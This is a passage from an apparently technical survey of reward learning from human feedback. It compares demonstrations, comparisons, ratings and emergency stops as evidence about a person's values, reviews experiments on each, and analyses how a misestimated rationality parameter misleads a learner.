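In the running example, suppose an error-free person will give one demonstration and answer one comparison among A, B and C. If the demonstration comes first and the person chooses A, that choice shows that the learner should compare B with C, and the two answers together yield an expected 1.5 bits. If the comparison comes first, comparing A with B looks as good as comparing B with C, since each has an expected gain of 0.81 bits. But if the learner compares A with B, it ends with 0.81 bits instead of 1.5, because the comparison already shows which of the two the person prefers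 and the demonstration adds nothing.

The theorem assumes that demonstrations follow the Boltzmann model, that the learner knows this model, and that answers are independent given the reward function. It also assumes that the learner can't influence what the person demonstrates. The learner in Jeon and colleagues' work could do this by choosing the start and the goal, so the theorem doesn't explain their result. It also doesn't imply that a demonstration is worth more than a comparison.

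The proof is complete for a single comparison but has a gap when there are several. It assumes that a series of comparisons chosen after the demonstration will be at least as informative as a series chosen before it. Planning the whole series would guarantee this, but the learner in the paper picks each comparison for its immediate gain. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that this doesn't always produce the best series.

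They also tested whether the demonstration should come before or after the comparisons, using four simulated tasks with 100 random reward functions in each. The learner received one demonstration and up to 15 comparisons. The learned weights were consistently but only slightly more accurate when the demonstration came first. Leaving out the demonstration reduced accuracy more, especially when there were few comparisons. Starting with demonstrations can be the wrong order if the learner's model of the demonstrator is wrong.

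### How many comparisons a demonstration saves

In another set of simulations, Bıyık and colleagues measured how many comparisons a single demonstration could replace. The tasks were driving on a motorway, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a goal with a Fetch robot arm. Using comparisons alone, the learner needed 30 in the driving task, 35 in the landing task and 20 in the arm task to estimate the weights as accurately as it did with one demonstration and ten comparisons. The demonstration therefore replaced 20, 25 and 10 comparisons respectively.

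These savings may be smaller against a better comparison-only learner. The learner chose its pairs by volume removal, which looks for questions whose answers it can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing a person the same movement twice gets the highest possible score under this method, because the person's choice is random, even though it reveals nothing. In later simulations, choosing pairs by expected information gain made learning faster in all four tasks. People also found these questions easier to answer, both in two simulated tasks (15 people) and with a physical Fetch arm (12 people).

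More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one in the landing task and, for roughly the first ten comparisons, in the driving task. In the arm task, three gave worse results than one, but better results than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to lower-quality demonstrations, which made the learner more confident in weights further from the true ones. This happened even though the learner assumed a β of only 0.02 for demonstrations, compared with 1 for comparisons. They recommend starting with a single demonstration.

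In their study of the full method with real people, 15 participants taught a physical Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each participant used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had picked these numbers so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated person.

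Participants judged that the robot taught with both demonstrations and comparisons did the task better, and more of them wanted to use that system again, both statistically significant differences. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and the system that learned only from demonstrations often put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that the robot never reached for the goal. Participants did not find the combined system significantly easier to use. The study had no group that used only comparisons, so it supports adding comparisons to demonstrations but doesn't show that real people's demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons needed.

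When a person can choose which channel to use, that choice is also evidence about their values. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected its path instead, so they presumably thought stopping it was better. Jeon and colleagues model this as another Boltzmann choice, with the types of feedback as the options. The learner can then infer more from the same feedback, but this requires knowing which types the person was considering.

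### Fitting one reward function to several kinds of answer

The order in which a learner collects answers can matter even if it processes them with Bayes' rule, which multiplies likelihoods and so gives the same result in any processing order. In practical systems, processing order often matters too, because they train a neural network on demonstrations and then adjust it with comparisons. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) warn in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that such a system may lose information that only the demonstrations contained.

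Another common approach is to learn a separate reward function from each channel and average them. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tried this with six kinds of simulated feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which assign a reward to a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons between two such descriptions

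Metz and colleagues generated 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. When used alone, other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, but each simulated description contained the average true reward of its group, and they acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect from people.

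Averaging all six reward functions worked as well as the best single kind of feedback for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but for the two-legged Walker2d it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to the reward functions that seemed more certain didn't reliably solve the problem. In preliminary experiments, averaging a selection of the six worked better than averaging them all.

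This is weak evidence against combining channels, because averaging their reward functions discards much of their information. Suppose one channel shows that B is worth 0.8, and another provides no information about B, so its reward function assigns B an arbitrary 0. The average is 0.4, although neither channel contains evidence that B is worth less than 0.8. A Bayesian learner would leave its estimate at 0.8, since the second channel's likelihood is the same whatever B is worth. Averaging also gives more influence to a reward function that uses larger numbers.

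Brown and colleagues' algorithm, LEOPARD, avoids averaging by turning every answer into a ranking and fitting one reward function to all the rankings. It ranks good demonstrations above whatever the system being trained has done so far, and bad demonstrations below it. For a course of behaviour τ, the likelihood is

exp(β r(τ)) / (exp(β r(τ)) + Σ exp(β r(τ′))),

with the sum running over every τ′ that ranks below τ. With only one alternative, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With several, it resembles the Boltzmann formula for demonstrations, but the sum covers only behaviour that the learner has on record. It therefore remains practical when nobody could list everything the person might have done.

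The learner minimises the sum of −ln P over all the rankings, plus a term that keeps the reward function smooth. If the total falls below ln 2, the reward function is consistent with every ranking, because a single reversed pair would make a likelihood smaller than ½ and add more than ln 2. The method assumes that the system never outperforms the good demonstrations. If it did, LEOPARD would still rank the system's behaviour below them.

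Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD in four simulated environments, running each combination of settings 16 times. They compared it with a system that learned from demonstrations and then comparisons, and with an earlier algorithm that used both. They report that LEOPARD did significantly better than either when feedback was limited, and that combining types of feedback was often better than using one. All the feedback came from simulated people. They based the amount of feedback on how much LEOPARD needed to perform moderately well with a single type, which may have put the other methods at a disadvantage.

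### A likelihood for each channel

Baur and colleagues give each channel its own likelihood instead of converting all the feedback to rankings. Their system, MAVRL, learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. A neural network estimates the reward of each action in each state and the uncertainty of that estimate. Training adjusts these estimates to make all the feedback probable without moving them further from the prior than necessary. The likelihoods determine how much each piece of feedback counts, so nobody has to decide how heavily to weight a demonstration against a comparison.

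The likelihood for stops illustrates how a new kind of answer can fit in. At each moment, the person's chance of pressing the button is

1 − exp(−λL),

where L is the reward the robot has lost by not taking the best actions, with recent losses counting for more, and λ measures how impatient the person is. If λ is 0.5 and L is 1, the chance is 39%. A stop is therefore evidence that the robot's recent actions were poor, and letting the robot continue is evidence that they were not.

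In one grid, the channels revealed different parts of the reward function. Two demonstrations gave confident reward estimates along the demonstrated paths but left most of the grid uncertain. With 256 comparisons, the learner covered more of the grid but overrated some squares that paths often crossed on the way to the goal. Ratings identified the goal but revealed little about its surroundings, while stops mainly marked places to avoid.

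The next table gives the results of training a policy on each learned reward function. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward function, and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
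| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging a jointed arm) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The best single channel varied by environment, whereas the combination never scored below 93. Averaging separately learned reward functions scored only 54.9 in the grid with a cliff, 47.3 in the grid with a trap and 59.9 in Lunar Lander. Baur and colleagues also found that, in the grids, MAVRL performed at least comparably to a standard method for approximating the posterior and took about five seconds instead of more than 150.

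The combination had an advantage in this table because it received all the feedback that the single channels received separately. In the grids, it had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a further test that gave every learner the same total number of answers. In the three environments that weren't grids, combinations matched or beat the best single channel. In the grids, taking all the answers from one informative channel often worked better than spreading them over several, and the strongest combinations used only two channels. This test counted a demonstration as one answer, the same as a rating, although people usually need much longer to give a demonstration.

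Combining channels also offers some protection when the learner is wrong about how noisy one of them is. Baur and colleagues made the simulated answers in one channel less reliable than the learner assumed. In the grids with a cliff and with sparse rewards, the learner that used all four channels kept at least 90% of its score when the unreliable channel was comparisons, ratings or stops. Learners that used only one of those channels kept 22% to 79%. But unreliable demonstrations reduced the combined learner's score to 38 in one grid and 50 in the other, because it gave them too much weight for the other three channels to correct. All the answers were simulated, and apart from these deliberate changes, their errors followed the learner's model.

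### Ratings to find the best items, comparisons to rank them

Ratings and comparisons can complement each other when there are many items and the best ones matter most. Quick ratings can cover the whole list, and comparisons can then separate the items that share the top mark. *The Benefits of Diversity*, by Fageot and colleagues, tests this approach. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, which explains why the approach could work.

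Suppose that a rating can only be "good" or "bad" and that both ratings and comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. If two excellent items are 5 and 6 units better than the fictive item, people will rate both "good" more than 99% of the time. In a direct comparison, they will pick the better one 73% of the time. Measured by the Fisher information from the case for pairwise comparisons, one such comparison gives the learner as much information about the gap as roughly 109 ratings of each item. The comparison would be the better choice even if it took eight times as long as a rating.

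*The Benefits of Diversity* tests the approach on 100 simulated items, a few of which are far better than the rest. The learner collects ratings, roughly estimates each item's score, and then uses the rest of its budget for comparisons, mostly between items that seem good. The paper measures success by the correlation between estimated and true scores, giving much more weight to the best items. The most favourable test also gave the learner each item's group, out of five. In that test, ratings and comparisons each had two possible answers, and a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating.

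With a budget of 100,000 ratings or the equivalent, this correlation was about 0.6 for either channel alone and more than 0.9 for a mixture. Giving each channel at least a tenth of the budget was enough to get most of the benefit, and the exact split beyond that hardly mattered.

The benefit of combining ratings and comparisons disappeared in a simpler test where all items counted equally, both kinds of answer took the same effort, and the learner chose pairs at random. Ratings, comparisons and an even mixture did about equally well, with comparisons slightly ahead. This suggests that the advantage comes from using low-effort ratings to decide which comparisons to ask for, and that it depends on giving the top of the list the most weight.

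No real people took part in either test. The budget of 100,000 would allow about 1,000 ratings per item, and each rating was an independent draw, so the learner could still learn something about excellent items from their rare "bad" ratings. Someone who gives a film top marks will probably do so again the next day, so repeated ratings from the same person would reveal less than they did in the simulation, and comparisons among the best items would be more valuable.

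## How noisy ratings are compared with comparisons

Whether a learner should ask for ratings or comparisons depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. The worked examples have assumed values for β and σ. This section calculates how noisy ratings would have to be for comparisons to reveal more, then looks at experiments with people.

### Break-even noise levels

Suppose the learner wants to measure the gap in reward between two options. It can ask a person to compare them, or ask for a rating of each and subtract one from the other. The difference between two ratings has variance 2σ². If two hypotheses disagree about the gap by a small amount δ, the ratings therefore separate them by δ²/4σ² nats. A comparison separates them by about ½β²p(1 − p)δ², where p is the chance that the person picks the better option. When the options are nearly equal, p is ½, and the two formulas become:

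- two ratings: δ² / 4σ²
- one comparison: β²δ² / 8

For close options, the comparison is more informative than the two ratings when βσ is greater than √2, or about 1.41. This threshold applies when the learner counts how many options the person has to look at. If the learner has a fixed number of answers instead, it should weigh two comparisons against the two ratings, and the threshold falls to 1.

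Wider gaps favour ratings, because the better option then wins nearly every comparison and the results reveal little about the gap's size. The next table gives the break-even σ at β = 5, on the running example's scale from 0 to 1.

| True gap | One comparison against two ratings | Equal numbers of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.23 |

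To measure a gap of 1 less precisely than comparisons do, ratings would need errors larger than the whole scale.

Comparisons benefit when the learner only has to identify the right hypothesis, because it can choose questions on which the hypotheses disagree. At the start of the running example, with β = 5, comparing B with C has the same expected information gain as one rating of B when σ is about 0.35. For comparing A with B, the break-even σ is about 0.5.

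### When both answers come from the same impression

Suppose a person's impression of an option's value equals the true reward plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The person reports this impression when asked for a rating, and picks the option that made the better impression when asked to compare two. The difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the person picks the better option with probability Φ(z), where z is the true difference in reward divided by σ√2 and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is the Thurstone model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, and it behaves much like the Bradley–Terry model.

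Two ratings carry Fisher information of 1/2σ² about the gap. A comparison carries this amount multiplied by

φ(z)² / (Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))),

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. For equal options, φ(0)² is 1/2π and the denominator is ¼, so the comparison keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information. The fraction is highest at this point. It drops to 44% when z is 1 and 13% when z is 2.

A comparison always loses some of the information in the ratings, because the learner could work out the comparison from the ratings but couldn't then recover them. Under the data-processing inequality, no manipulation of data can add information to it. The 64% ceiling applies to measuring a gap. When two hypotheses are far apart, a comparison can keep a slightly larger share of the evidence between them, though never all of it. In the running example with σ = 0.2, comparing A with B gives 0.90 nats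 of evidence for H1 over H2, while the difference between their ratings gives 2.25 nats.

Per answer, a comparison of two close options reveals 27% more than a rating, because it draws on two impressions instead of one. But the person still has to look at both options. If looking takes most of the time, a comparison takes about as long as two ratings and reveals less. Comparisons are therefore better only if people are noisier or more biased when they rate, or if a comparison takes less than 64% as long as two ratings.

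### Experiments on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues tested whether people are noisier when they rate than when they compare, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks and paid each worker 20 cents. On average, half the workers on each task answered with numbers, such as the distance between two cities. The others saw the same questions in pairs and chose the one with the larger answer. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, counting a tie as half an error.

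The next table gives revised figures that Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues published in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016). The times are medians for a whole task.

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, converted ratings | Time, comparisons | Time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
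| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The revision weakened the most striking original result. In the 2014 paper, converted ratings of city distances were wrong 46% of the time instead of 20%, and comparisons also had a slight advantage for taglines.

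In six of the seven tasks, ratings converted into comparisons were less accurate than direct comparisons. They would have been equally accurate if people compared two options by rating each in their heads and picking the higher number. Shah and colleagues infer that a comparison usually contains less noise than the difference between two ratings, so the data-processing inequality doesn't show which method is better.

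Comparisons can produce fewer errors than ratings without being more informative, because they reduce two impressions to a single choice. To make up for that loss, the noise in a comparison has to be at least 20% lower than the noise in the difference between two ratings, since √(2/π) is 0.80. A rough calculation, which treats all the pairs in a task as equally far apart, gives reductions of 39% for circles, 34% for piano notes, 20% for spelling, 15% for ages and 12% for distances. Only circles and piano notes clearly exceed the 20% threshold, even though the calculation favors comparisons by ignoring saturation.

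The timing data support comparisons more strongly. The comparison version took between 44% and 73% as long as the rating version, and less than 64% in every task except the taglines. When options are close, this speed advantage would be enough to favour comparisons even if both kinds of answer came from equally noisy impressions.

Five of the seven tasks are about facts, though, and people may judge values differently. The other two, on taglines and search results, involve something like a preference and have no right answers, so the researchers counted how often workers disagreed with one another. Disagreement can reflect differences in taste as well as noise, and workers disagreed slightly more often when comparing taglines than when rating them.

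The researchers also combined answers from five randomly chosen workers per version to estimate the true quantities, and repeated this 100 times for three of the tasks. They measured the squared error of the estimates and Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Kendall's tau, comparisons | Kendall's tau, ratings |
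|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better order in all three tasks and clearly smaller errors for distances. The difference in squared error for spelling is too small to mean anything. The tau of 0.085 is surprising because it means the order was barely better than random, even though individual workers' ratings misordered only 20% of pairs in the revised figures. One possible explanation is that the method averaged the workers' raw numbers, so a single worker with wildly wrong distances could outweigh the other four. If so, part of the advantage of comparisons comes from how the researchers combined the ratings.

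### Why the better channel stays better

Shah and colleagues show that, once there are enough answers, the size of the data set doesn't determine whether ratings or comparisons are better. They study the minimax error, which is the expected error of the best possible method on the reward function that is hardest for that method.

Suppose n ratings are spread evenly over d items. Each item gets n/d ratings, and averaging them leaves an expected squared error per item of

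σ² d / n.

For n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, with Thurstone noise of standard deviation s, the error lies between

c₁ s² d / n and c₂ s² d / n.

The numbers c₁ and c₂ depend on s and on how far apart the rewards can be, but not on n or d. Doubling the number of answers halves the error for both ratings and comparisons, so once that number is large, the better method stays better by about the same factor as more answers are collected. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend collecting a few answers of each kind to questions with known solutions, measuring the noise, and using the result to choose between the methods. Questions about preferences have no known solutions, so the noise can't be measured this way.

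The bounds are too loose to show whether ratings or comparisons are better in practice. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and s is 1, the constants in the 2014 paper are about 0.000018 and 10,100. Comparisons are then guaranteed to be better only if σ is above 100, and ratings only if σ is below about 0.004. Any realistic σ falls between these values. Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary to future work.

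In the simpler test in *The Benefits of Diversity*, ratings, comparisons and a mixture of the two did about equally well. This fits the prediction that neither ratings nor comparisons gain a growing advantage as the number of answers increases.

For the rates to match, the pairs must also be chosen well. Suppose the learner arranges the items in a chain and compares each only with its neighbours. To find the gap between the two ends, it has to add up every gap along the way, and the errors accumulate. Shah and colleagues prove that the total squared error grows at least as fast as d³/n, compared with d²/n when the learner compares every pair or compares all the items with one central item. Ratings on a common scale don't have this problem, because each one measures an item directly.

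### What biased ratings cost

A systematic distortion does not average out as noise does. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, analyse a learner that has a fixed set of rated actions and must choose one action for each situation. They assume that an option worth r receives an average rating of h(r), where h(0) = 0 and h increases with r. The average ratings therefore put options in the right order but stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. In the main example, r lies between 0 and 1 and h(r) = r², so options worth 0.1 and 0.2 receive average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04.

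The learner treats these ratings as rewards. Because the average ratings put the actions in the right order, enough ratings of every action will reveal the best one, but small gaps at the bottom of the scale take many more ratings to detect. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and δ, with equal noise in their ratings. Their average ratings approach 0 and δ², and after n ratings of each action, the error in those averages is proportional to 1/√n. The learner can't reliably tell the actions apart until δ² exceeds this error, so the loss it risks shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1/4). Halving the loss takes 16 times as many ratings instead of four.

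Ji and colleagues state a lower bound with this slow rate for the squared scale, but their proof doesn't establish it. The proof uses rewards of ½ and ½ + σ/n^(1/4), and squaring hardly changes the gap between rewards there. With σ = 1 and 10,000 ratings, the two average ratings would differ by about ten times their standard error, so the learner would almost never choose the wrong action. The slow rate requires the rewards being compared to lie where the person's scale is nearly flat.

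A second result concerns data that include the best action but cover some others thinly. A pessimistic learner subtracts from each action's average rating a safety margin based on the variance and number of ratings. If extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution, a few wild ratings can throw off a rarely rated action's average by more than the margin. Ji and colleagues construct a case in which the learner's expected loss then stays above a fixed amount, however much data it has. A learner that knew the exact shape of the noise could set a large enough margin, but nobody is likely to know the shape of the noise in real people's ratings.

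Comparisons look much better in this analysis because its assumptions favor them. It assumes that the person compares options according to the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards, so there is no bias, and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Ji and colleagues then remove this advantage by applying the same distortion to comparisons, so that the person compares h(r) instead of r. With two actions and β = 1, they find that the number of ratings needed is less than 0.25σ² times the number of comparisons needed. Ratings would then need fewer answers whenever σ is 2 or less, which includes very noisy ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

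That threshold is too favourable to ratings because it assumes more comparisons than are needed to find the better action. The break-even formula for equal numbers of answers gives σ = 1 when β is 1, so comparisons can still do better than ratings when σ is between 1 and 2.

Ji and colleagues argue that people's comparisons are probably less biased than their ratings, because comparisons have worked so well in practice. This evidence is indirect, since practical success has many other possible causes. The source of the bias also matters. Someone who is reluctant to give low ratings may still compare accurately, but someone who underestimates how useful a modest improvement is will give distorted ratings and comparisons.

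### When dropping detail improves a ranking

Some questionnaires ask people which option they prefer and how strongly. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that a learner can sometimes rank items more accurately by discarding the strength ratings. This seems to contradict the data-processing inequality.

In Xu and colleagues' model, an answer has a direction and a grade, such as "slightly" or "strongly". The direction depends on the gap between the two items, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The grade is random, and its distribution is the same whatever the gap. One counting method adds up an item's grades, with a minus sign for each loss. A second method ignores the grades and counts every win as 1 and every loss as −1. Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of answers grows, the chance of misordering two items without the grades becomes negligible compared with the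 chance when using them. They prove a similar result for rankings of many items.

Suppose a person prefers A to B 60% of the time and each grade from 1 to 4 is equally likely. The number of answers needed for a given reliability is proportional to the variance of the scores divided by the square of their mean. This ratio is 0.96/0.2² = 24 for wins and losses and 7.25/0.5² = 29 for grades. A learner that adds up grades needs about 21% more answers because the grades randomly give some answers more weight than others.

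The data-processing inequality applies to the best possible use of the data, and adding up these grades is not the best use. A learner using Bayes' rule would compare the probability of each answer under rival hypotheses about the gap. In this model, the grade is equally probable under all of them, so it cancels and only the direction matters. Dropping the grades therefore loses no information and prevents the counting method from misusing them. If people choose "strongly" more often when the gap is wide, as one would expect, dropping the grades does lose information.

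Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. They kept films with at least 200 ratings and, for each pair of films, calculated the difference between the two ratings given by each person who had rated both. They used 70% of these differences to predict which film the remaining people had rated higher. Counting wins, meaning how many people rated each film higher, predicted this significantly better than adding up the differences. But the test scored only which film each person preferred, which counting wins is suited to predict. The film that wins more votes may not have the higher average rating, as in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' example of frequent weak preferences outvoting rarer strong ones.

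### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot responses

The speed advantage found on Mechanical Turk may be smaller for chatbot responses, because most of the work is reading them. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers took at most about 10% longer to state the size of a preference than to choose between responses. If both answers come from the same impression of the gap between the responses, the choice keeps at most 64% of the information in the stated amount. Even if stating an amount takes 10% longer, the stated amounts could have about 43% more variance before choosing became the better use of a labeller's time. The study did not measure whether stating an amount adds that much noise.

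In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses, generated by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. People rated single responses from 1 to 7. In a separate task, they saw two responses to the same request and either chose the one they preferred or called them equal. For 500 pairs, the researchers checked whether the ratings led to the same result as the comparison.

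| Ratings and comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| One favours a response, the other is a tie | 45.0% |
| Opposite verdicts | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. Three quarters of those disagreements involve a tie, and ties are common when people have only seven scores to choose from and often give the highest. When neither method produced a tie, the two favoured the same response about two thirds of the time. Overall agreement of about 40% is still low, because unrelated verdicts with the same shares of ties and wins would match in 33% of pairs.

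Much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons may come from differences between people, since people also disagree when they give the same kind of feedback. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring rule, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time. These results give little reason to think that switching from ratings to comparisons creates more disagreement than switching to a different person. Pairs with conflicting verdicts were also closer in quality, as one would expect if noise caused the conflicts.

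Whether people are asked to rate or compare responses also seems to affect what they attend to. In one example, people comparing two responses preferred the more detailed one and found the other dull, while those rating the responses marked the detailed one down for being dense and not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which raters score denser responses higher and people making comparisons favour accuracy, so the direction of any such effect is unclear.

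To test whether ratings or comparisons train a better system, Bansal and colleagues fitted one reward model to ratings and another to comparisons. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both kinds of labels because human labels on that scale would have cost too much. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each unseen request, and human judges compared the chosen response with one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

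When the judges compared responses, randomly chosen Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time. Responses chosen by the rating-trained model won 39.2%, and those chosen by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When the judges rated each response separately, the rating-trained model improved on random choice by 5 percentage points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3. The comparison-trained model had a clear advantage only when the judges were also making comparisons.

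## What happens when the model of the human is wrong

All the information figures so far assume that the learner has the correct probability of each answer under each hypothesis. In practice it has to estimate these probabilities, and if the estimates are wrong, more answers can make it more confident in the wrong reward function.

### How an overestimated β turns mistakes into evidence

Suppose H1 is true, so A is better than B by 0.2 for this person, and their β is 5. They still pick B by mistake 27% of the time. Under H4, B is better by 0.2. If the learner uses the correct β of 5, one choice of B multiplies the odds of H4 over H1 by exp(5 × 0.2), or 2.7. If it uses a β of 50, the same choice multiplies them by exp(50 × 0.2), or about 22,000, because a person with that β would almost never pick the worse option.

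Later answers can correct this, since each choice of A cancels one choice of B. But if the person answers five times, there is a 12% chance that most of the answers are mistakes. In that case, a learner that started with even odds between H1 and H4 and assumed a β of 50 would be more than 99.99% sure of the wrong one. With the right β, it would be 73% sure of the wrong one after three mistakes out of five.

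More answers may not help when the hypotheses differ on the size of a gap. The next table shows what a learner concludes about H1 and H2 from comparisons of A with B when the person's β is 5. A negative number means the average answer favours the false hypothesis.

| Assumed β | Average evidence for H1 when H1 is true (nats) | Average evidence for H2 when H2 is true (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
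| 5 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 8.1 | −0.54 |

When H2 is true, the person picks B about once in 56 answers. If the learner assumes a β of 50, a choice of B is very unlikely under H1 but practically impossible under H2, so it adds 30 nats of evidence for H1. Each choice of A adds only 0.000045 nats for H2, so the learner would need about 660,000 of them to cancel one choice of B.

A learner that assumes a β of 0.5 has the opposite problem. It overestimates how often people make mistakes, so it infers a strong preference for A from an ordinary person's answers and moves towards H2 when H1 is true. The shift is slow, taking about 59 answers on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 for H2.

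The damage also depends on which questions the learner asks. If H2 is true and the learner asks the person to compare B with C instead, the person's frequent mistakes make H2 look more likely, so the learner that assumes a β of 50 reaches the right conclusion.

### Measuring β instead of assuming it

Ghosal and colleagues propose measuring β separately for each type of feedback. They tell a person which reward function to pursue, collect feedback, and choose the β that makes that feedback most probable. The learner then uses this β to infer an unknown reward function.

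They first tested this on simulated people in 10-by-10 grids, where the reward for each step depended on the tile's colour, one of four. For each channel, they calibrated β with four known reward functions and five answers per function, then used five more answers to infer an unknown reward function. The fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average, and the learner did about as well as one that knew the true β.

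A learner that always assumed a β of 1 did much worse when people were noisier than this value implies. When people were more reliable, its reward estimates were less accurate, but the behaviour it chose was about as good. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing too low rather than too high when β is uncertain.

Overestimating a person's rationality can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a mistake lowers the person's reward by Δ. A learner that assumes a rationality coefficient of β̂ gives that mistake a probability of at most exp(−β̂Δ) under the true reward function. This bound shrinks exponentially as β̂ rises, so the mistake becomes stronger evidence against the true function. A higher β̂ also concentrates the learner's beliefs on fewer reward functions, which makes it overconfident.

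Their third reason is that if a person never errs, the true reward function makes that person's choices at least as probable as any other reward function does, whatever β̂ is. The proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the running example contradicts the claim. If H1 is true and a perfect demonstrator picks A, a learner with β̂ = 5 gives that choice 73% probability under H1 and 98% under H2, so it favours H2. This error does no harm while A is available.

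### Biases that look like noise

Real people also make systematic errors, which no value of β describes exactly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases in demonstrations. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, people with an extremal bias attended to the most intense moments, and optimistic people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The learner had no model of these biases and treated everyone as Boltzmann-rational.

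Fitting β helped with the first two biases. When simulated people were both myopic and extremal, a learner that assumed a β of 1 lost 37% of the reward it could have gained over random behaviour. Fitting β reduced the loss to 11%, and a learner with an exact model of both biases lost 5%. The margins of error were wide, at around 10 percentage points.

Fitting β did not help when the person was optimistic. For a myopic person, roughly the same β fits every reward function, so a β fitted on known rewards is still useful when the reward is unknown. The best-fitting β varies more across reward functions for an optimistic person. When the optimism was extreme, the Boltzmann model did not describe the person's behaviour well under any reward function.

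However, a model that fits the behaviour well can still fail to identify the reward function. With extreme myopia, the Boltzmann model described the behaviour well and the fitted β was stable, but nearly every candidate reward function fitted equally well, so the learner couldn't tell which was correct. A learner that knew the exact bias did better. As Chan and colleagues found, a bias can be informative to a learner that models it correctly.

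Some biases affect only certain kinds of feedback. Someone who misjudges how a robot will respond to the controls may plan a poor demonstration, but the mistake need not affect their choice between two finished paths. A learner that can identify the bias could therefore switch to a different kind of feedback.

### Seven people and a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The screen displayed the reward for each colour. They deliberately made demonstrations awkward by having the grid advance six steps a second and the marker keep sliding in its last direction if a participant pressed no key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

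The researchers tested each reward function in turn, using a β fitted to the person's feedback on the other four. The fitted β gave better results from demonstrations than assuming a β of 1 (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost without error. The clearest improvement came when the learner could choose between the two channels (p = 0.0001).

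These results show that β can differ between channels, but they don't show that people are generally worse at demonstrating, because the researchers designed the controls to be difficult. The 35 trials also came from only seven people, so the p-values are too small if the test treated the trials as independent.

Calibration measures how reliably someone pursues a reward function shown on a screen, which may differ from how reliably they judge what they themselves value. It also takes effort, since the simulations used 20 calibration answers for each channel before the five from which the learner inferred the reward. Ghosal and colleagues note that a learner could instead estimate β and an unknown reward function together, but they did not test this.

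### Which errors a learner can tolerate

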